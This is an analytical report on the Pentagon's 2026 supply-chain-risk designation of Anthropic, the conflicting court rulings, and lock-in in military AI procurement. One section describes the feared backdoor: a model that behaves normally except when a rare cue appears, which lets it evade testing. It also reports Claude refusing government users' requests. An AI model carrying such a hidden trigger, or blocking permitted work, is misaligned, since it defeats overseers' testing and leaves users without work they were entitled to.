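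In an internal memo that The Information reportedly obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But he was describing a rival that had just made a deal with the customer Anthropic was losing. The redactions in the released contract make it impossible to tell how much OpenAI conceded.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Both laws are meant to prevent sabotage of government technology, and both require officials to find that less drastic measures aren't reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

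| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | A range of information technology that agencies use |
| What officials may do | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for those systems | Bar an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
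| Advance warning to the supplier | The statute doesn't require it | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful (September 25, 2026) |

Neither law lets the defense secretary stop civilian agencies from buying a product or tell military contractors whom they may deal with outside their military contracts. The government conceded in the California case that Hegseth's order to contractors had no basis in statute.

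On March 26, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military gets AI during a war. They agreed, though, to hear the case quickly.

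Lin's final ruling in August went further than the injunction. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't meet section 3252's definition of a risk, which she read as covering hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, made the assessment instead. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

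In September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk, had notified Anthropic promptly, and had given the company a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards.

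Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts and from the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and defense contractors can use it in their other work.

### Could Anthropic turn Claude against the military?

Michael's four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government offered no evidence that this was possible. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can't quietly update one either, because each new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

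The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a model that behaves normally except when its input contains a rare cue could pass every test that doesn't include the cue. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference was that the Pentagon said it didn't trust Anthropic.

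The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. It argued that a supplier can create an operational risk without intending sabotage if it is able to withhold or alter an important technology or put conditions on its use.

The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly. It noted that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Lin had seen little significance in what appears to be the same dispute. By her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with another supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon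 that the company had no objection to it.

The majority's reasoning could make safeguards a liability for suppliers. CAISI's testing helps companies strengthen their models' refusals, but under this ruling a refusal that blocks a government user can help justify excluding the company. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Its concern is reasonable, but the majority also relied on Anthropic's rejection of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

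### Punishment for refusing, or for speaking out?

Anthropic argued that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had rejected the contract term without commenting publicly.

Lin sided with Anthropic, largely because of the government's own words. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The ban also came one day after Amodei's public refusal, which suggested retaliation. For two years before that, the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits without calling them a security risk.

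The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting the term, and not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The two courts were judging different actions, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. A disagreement over contract terms is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying from a company, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. That disagreement doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor couldn't use Claude for unrelated work. A wish to make an example of Anthropic explains those measures more convincingly.

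On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose if the court rehears the case.

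### Testing continued during the ban

In early March 2026, several Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems to comply with Trump's order. CAISI is also part of the department, but according to Axios, its updated testing agreement with Anthropic was still in effect on May 5, two months after the Pentagon's section 4713 designation.

Officials had good reason to keep the testing partnership separate from the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic. The public, criminals and foreign governments could all use Claude whether or not the Pentagon bought it, so the government still needed to know how dangerous the model was. If officials believed that Anthropic might tamper with its models, they had even more reason to examine them. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, later allowed for such arrangements.

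The dispute may have affected CAISI. Axios noted that officials had reportedly pushed out CAISI's director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. Axios didn't say why, and the testing partnership continued after Burns left.

### The agencies that kept using Claude

The military did not stop using Claude immediately. In March, US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by The Intercept. Trump and Hegseth had both allowed a six-month transition, so this did not necessarily breach the ban. But it shows that commanders were relying on Claude in combat days after the Pentagon had declared it a security risk.

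Other agencies wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about it before making it available outside the company. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no charge to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos. Lin also cites reports that NASA had begun deploying it, as had the NSA despite the Pentagon's ban. The NSA appears to have kept its access, apart from an interruption during the June export-control dispute.

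Civilian sales recovered more slowly. On October 27, eight months after suspending Anthropic's models, GSA announced a new discount deal with the company. The deal came two months after Lin's final ruling, while the Pentagon's own ban was still in force.

### Did cooperation give Anthropic a lasting advantage?

Anthropic had given government testers access to its models since 2024, passed an 18-month security review and let the Pentagon test each new version of Claude. None of this seems to have mattered when Hegseth decided to bar the company. In Lin's account of the case, neither side relied on CAISI's tests. The Pentagon's own tests were more relevant to its fear of hidden flaws, and its records didn't explain why those tests were inadequate.

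Another reading is that cooperation does help a supplier, but only while the supplier accepts the buyer's terms. Hegseth's ultimatum fits this reading, because he was willing to keep Anthropic if it gave way. Michael's email of March 4 fits it too. OpenAI had been a testing partner for just as long and kept its place by agreeing to terms the Pentagon could accept.

xAI's case counts against that reading. It accepted the Pentagon's terms and got access to classified systems before it had a published testing agreement. Accepting the terms therefore seems to have been enough, with or without a record of cooperation. To show that cooperation added something, a testing partner would have to do better than another company that had agreed to the same terms, and there is no public example of this at the Pentagon.

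The government's lawyers later complicated both readings by saying that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract. Lin concluded that accepting the terms on February 27 wouldn't have saved Anthropic. The ultimatum and the March 4 email are better evidence of what officials wanted at the time, because the lawyers were defending a decision already made.

Worry about misuse may also explain both Anthropic's cooperation with testers and its refusals. A company that invites testers in for that reason is more likely to insist on limits when it sells. If so, the most willing testing partners could be the most likely to clash with a customer that wants no limits, though OpenAI avoided such a clash.

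Cooperation was more useful to Anthropic outside the Pentagon. In California, its clearances and years of untroubled government work helped persuade Lin that the security concerns were a pretext. Lin also asked why officials would collaborate on Mythos with a company they considered a threat. Anthropic's early briefings probably made that collaboration easier, but agencies mainly wanted the model for its hacking ability, and might have wanted it even if its developer had never worked with CAISI. The terms that ended the Pentagon relationship also mattered much less to civilian buyers such as NASA, which have no use for autonomous weapons.

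## Whether early suppliers are hard to displace

The fourth premise, that early suppliers are now hard to displace, can mean that a buyer can't easily leave a particular company (*lock-in*) or that a small group of companies shares the business and outsiders can't get in (*closure*). The Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic and turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI can count against lock-in, because the Pentagon was able to leave a supplier. It can also count as evidence of closure, because all three replacements had won the same kind of award as Anthropic in 2025.

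### When it pays to switch

Suppose an agency pays Larkmoor, the imaginary AI company from earlier, $20 a month for each of 10,000 users, or $2.4 million a year. A rival offers an equally good model for $15. Switching would save $600,000 a year, but retraining staff, rebuilding software and getting the new system authorized would cost $1 million.

Switching would leave the agency $400,000 worse off if it needs the service for only 12 more months. The agency would break even after 20 months. Over 27 months, the length of OpenAI's current OneGov agreement, it would save $1.35 million and come out $350,000 ahead after the cost of switching. Whether the agency is locked in therefore depends on how far ahead it plans. An official who has to find the $1 million switching cost in a single year's budget may stay with Larkmoor even though leaving would eventually save money.

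Larkmoor can make the same calculation. Spread over 10,000 users and 27 months, $1 million comes to about $3.70 per user per month, so Larkmoor can charge up to that much more than its rival before the agency gains by leaving. It could keep the customer by cutting its price from $20 to $18. The discount would look like healthy competition from outside, but the agency would still be paying $3 more than the rival's price.

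The $1 million is invented, and most of the disagreement about lock-in is really about how large the true figure is.

### Where the costs come from

An agency can replace a chatbot in a browser window fairly easily, but a model built into other software is harder to replace because engineers have written instructions to suit it, connected it to databases and tools, and checked its answers on the agency's own work. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the engineers have to repeat much of the checking.

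Staff training probably does less to make early suppliers hard to displace. One defense official told DefenseScoop in September 2026 that staff must run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in, because using AI is "a different skill" they need to learn. But most of that skill carries over from one chatbot to another, so learning it makes an office dependent on chatbots in general more than on any one company.

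Rights to data and software can matter more. Suppose the Army lets Larkmoor train a special version of its model on 50,000 maintenance reports. The Army can give the same reports to a rival, but it may have no right to the specially trained model or to the test questions Larkmoor's engineers wrote for it. In a prototype agreement, the two sides negotiate these rights case by case. The 2025 agreements are heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how well the Pentagon protected itself.

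Security authorizations also slow a change of supplier, mainly when the new supplier has no authorization and must first go through a long review. If two companies' models are already authorized for the same network, an agency can switch between them without that wait. Authorizations therefore protect established companies from newcomers but do little to protect them from each other.

### The cheap first year

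A very low introductory price can get a product into an agency before anyone has compared the long-term costs. In 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, Microsoft gave agencies free upgrades to its more advanced security products for a limited period and sent consultants to install them. Former Microsoft employees later told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because replacing the products would be so much trouble. Microsoft said it had been responding to an urgent government request for help.

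The $1 offers that AI companies made in 2025 also combined a nominal price for about a year with help getting started. But Microsoft was adding to products that many agencies already used throughout their offices, so a rival had to work with Microsoft's software or replace much of it. The AI companies made their offers within weeks of each other, and an agency could try several for a few dollars. The Office of Personnel Management still has access to four AI tools.

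The 2026 prices also suggest that few civilian agencies became locked in during the first year. OpenAI offered them half-price tokens with no minimum purchase, which a company would have little reason to do if its customers couldn't leave. But OpenAI may have wanted to increase use before raising prices later, so the prices set after the new agreement ends, at the end of 2028, will be better evidence.

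### Production without a new competition

An early supplier's clearest legal advantage comes from the law on prototype agreements. Once a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a production deal without a new competition, as long as it originally chose the company through competitive procedures. The U.S. Code defines this *follow-on production* broadly enough to include sustaining a product or expanding its use, so the provision suits software as well as aircraft.

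The department itself decides whether a prototype has succeeded. If the production deal could cost more than $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the defense committees in Congress.

In December 2022, Congress loosened these rules to let the Pentagon make a follow-on award even if its original request for proposals didn't mention one, and the Department of Defense (2023) amended its purchasing regulations to match. A rival that ignored a small prototype project might therefore miss its chance at a much larger sale.

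The four 2025 agreements appear eligible for production awards. Federal records list at least three of them as "competed", and all four probably came from a commercial solutions opening, a type of open call that counts as competitive. No production award to any of the four companies is public, and the law permits such awards without requiring them. The law also favors none of the four. If all of them complete their prototypes, the Pentagon can choose among them, but a fifth company would first have to win a prototype agreement or persuade officials to hold a new competition. The law therefore contributes more to keeping other companies out (closure) than to tying the Pentagon to one supplier (lock-in).

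The same law can help newcomers. Startups complain about the "Valley of Death", the gap between a successful prototype and a contract large enough to sustain the company. A small company can go bankrupt waiting for the Pentagon to organize a second competition, a delay that a large contractor can easily survive. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in July 2026, officials in the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office seized on follow-on production a decade ago as a way to bridge that gap.

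The Pentagon uses this route much more than it used to. The Bulletin reports that follow-on production awards under "other transaction" authority rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024. That was about an eighth of the $18 billion in "other transaction" awards in 2024, and the totals cover all kinds of technology. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon didn't know which agreements had moved from prototype to production, and the Government Accountability Office found in September 2025 that the data were still poor. There is therefore no reliable figure for how often a prototype leads to an uncontested sale.

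### Replacing Claude on classified systems

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best test of how hard it is to displace an early supplier, because the department had come to depend on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He called this a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said troops would have been stuck with the model if it had fallen behind its competitors.

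Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on February 27 and gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. In mid-March, CDAO head Cameron Stanley expected US operations in Iran to keep using Anthropic's products for more than a month before the move could begin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

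By September 10, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence, had switched "months ago". On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

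The change took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Some private companies moved sooner. Within days of the ban, an investor named Harstrick said that companies in his portfolio were already replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief. Most of them worked on large defense contracts and interpreted the Pentagon's requirements strictly. They had a strong reason to hurry, since keeping Claude could have meant losing their main customer.

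Seven months is fast for the Pentagon, which took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a facility clearance. But the president had ordered the department to leave, so it would have gone ahead at almost any price, unlike the agency in the Larkmoor example, which leaves only if it can recover its $1 million. The Pentagon has not published what the change cost. The episode shows that Claude was replaceable, but not whether an ordinary buyer would have replaced it for a slightly better deal.

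It is also hard to tell how much the change disrupted military work. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than either. But he had led the department's side of the dispute, so he was unlikely to criticize the transition. He was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the users had before, and any supplier's new model would probably have been an improvement.

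Another official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, lacked features such as access to email. Claude was never on that platform, so removing it can't have caused the problem, and the complaint isn't evidence that Claude was difficult to replace.

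A tenth of the classified work was still on Claude in mid-September, and it is unclear whether the October halt covered everything in the department. Parts of the NSA, for example, had Mythos 5 in June before temporarily losing it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In May, Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). If the NSA still uses Mythos because it is the better product, the agency isn't locked in.

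### The company between the model and the user

Maven lost a major AI supplier, Google, before it lost Claude, and the program continued both times. Google let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and other companies, including Palantir, Amazon and eventually Anthropic, carried on the work.

Palantir has been much harder to displace. Maven is now a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the military budget, and the Bulletin reports that the department has spread Palantir's platform throughout the armed forces. The platform connects to the military's data, and users learn its screens and procedures. Much of this can stay the same when the underlying model changes.

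This may explain why Maven moved off Claude months before some other systems did, although Michael didn't give a reason and Maven may simply have had priority. If this explanation is right, a platform that accepts several models makes each model easier to replace but makes the platform's owner harder to replace. Most of the advantage of being early would then go to the owner, which doesn't appear in any of NIST's announcements of testing partners.

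### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements that widened its choice of suppliers for classified networks. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promised to build a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". The announcement listed seven companies, and the department added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense.

The eight companies sell different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, make leading models and had won prototype agreements in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose those three and Google to share its main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use. An officer who wanted to replace Claude with another leading model in May would have looked mostly to the same three model makers as the year before.

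The exception was Reflection, a startup that develops open models, like Meta's Llama. It had not released a model to the public when the Pentagon chose it. In her July letter, Senator Warren asked what criteria the department had used to choose the company. Reflection's selection shows that a young company could join the group without a long record as a supplier, or even a publicly available product.

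It is less clear that other startups could follow. One of Reflection's investors is 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. According to the Bulletin, he took the lead on the investment. Warren asked whether anyone at the Pentagon had been in touch with him or his representatives about the award. There is no public evidence that he influenced it, and the Pentagon had a good reason to want an American open model, because a developer can't easily withdraw a model if the government holds its own copy. Withdrawal was the Pentagon's great fear about Claude. But because Reflection has ties to the president's family, its award is weak evidence that newcomers in general could win similar ones.

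Reflection had no published testing agreement, either. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI was the only one of the eight with one, since CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI four days later. An early testing partnership was therefore not a requirement for joining the group.

The agreements also gave the Pentagon more bargaining power. Officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" standard, according to *New York Times* reporting that Warren cites. A buyer that could use new suppliers to put pressure on an existing one did not depend heavily on it. Warren objected that the government had too much power over its suppliers. She also asked whether all eight had accepted the same terms. If they had, a company that wanted stricter limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons might be excluded for that reason,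 however good its model was.

### Gemini's head start on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a second case in which one supplier had a head start. It opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, although the department had said in December that both would follow soon (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

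Google therefore had the platform's users to itself for almost nine months. The War Department says those users deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the first five. If an office has built an agent around Gemini to sort supply requests, moving it to ChatGPT means rebuilding and retesting it. Many of these agents may be very simple, though. The official who preferred Claude at home told Vincent in September that "I can't build agents" on the platform, which is hard to reconcile with the department's figure unless the official and the department meant different things by "agents."

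The arrival of two rivals is evidence that the department isn't locked in to Google by contract. Both had security approval to handle sensitive unclassified information, and users can now choose a different model on a platform they already know. The department hasn't published how many people use each model. If most still choose Gemini a year from now, the reason could be habit, quality or the cost of rebuilding agents, and only the last would clearly be lock-in.

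All three models on GenAI.mil come from companies that won prototype agreements in 2025. Anthropic was the only other winner that year, and its absence is unrelated to switching costs. GenAI.mil is therefore similar to the classified networks, where users can change suppliers but have few makers of leading models to choose from.

### Money and lobbying

The Bulletin examined nine AI companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Together, they had more than $5.8 billion set aside for defense work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defense-related lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60%.

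These figures show that the companies have become more active in Washington, as one would expect of suppliers trying to protect their position. But they don't show whether the spending helped the companies win contracts, because the magazine chose them partly for having won awards and had no losing companies to compare them with. The companies may also have lobbied more because they had more contracts.

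The $5.8 billion also covers far more than frontier models. The Pentagon initially committed only about $8 million under its four 2025 agreements, and companies such as Microsoft sell the department many other things. Even $5.8 billion is less than 1% of a defense budget of nearly $1 trillion. The five biggest traditional contractors, led by Lockheed Martin, receive about a third of the department's contract money and spend much more on influence, hundreds of millions of dollars according to the Bulletin.

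The AI companies are still small by defense contracting standards, so Congress or the Pentagon could still change the rules before the companies become hard to displace. The traditional defense industry, by comparison, consolidated from dozens of companies to five over about two decades, after a deputy defense secretary warned executives at a 1993 dinner to expect deep budget cuts.

### What could keep the market open

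The White House budget office addressed lock-in directly in M-25-22, its April 2025 guidance on how agencies should buy AI. The office told agencies to seek contract terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier, require the old supplier to pass on what it knows, and make prices clear. The guidance also limits companies' use of an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial models without the agency's consent.

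If such terms cut the Larkmoor agency's switching cost from $1 million to $400,000, switching would pay for itself in eight months, and Larkmoor could charge only about $1.50 more than its rival over 27 months. But no clause can make a second model respond to instructions the same way as the first, so the agency would still need to do some retesting. The guidance also exempts national security systems, which include the classified networks where the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude.

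In December 2024, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. The bill would have required the Pentagon to hold a competition each time it bought cloud computing or foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It would also have kept the rights to government data with the government. The bill did not pass that year.

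A rule like this would address closure more directly than M-25-22 does, since outsiders could compete regularly. If read literally, it would also leave less room for follow-on production awards, which could bring back the Valley of Death for small companies. A reasonable compromise might let a successful prototype lead to a short production agreement, with an open competition when it expires. The first agreement could keep the startup in business, and its rivals would know when to prepare their offers.

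The Pentagon's remedy has been to use several suppliers at once. If the imaginary agency already had the rival's model installed and authorized, moving the remaining work might cost $200,000 instead of $1 million and pay for itself in four months. But the agency would have to pay to maintain both models, even if it never switched. For the military, having lost Claude during a war probably makes that expense worthwhile.

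Having several suppliers helps only if the buyer knows how they compare. Warren asked the Pentagon how it chooses a model for a particular job and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy. A permanent set of tests drawn from real military work would let officials try a new model in days, even one from a company they had never bought from. Without such tests, they would have little basis for choosing a supplier they don't already know.
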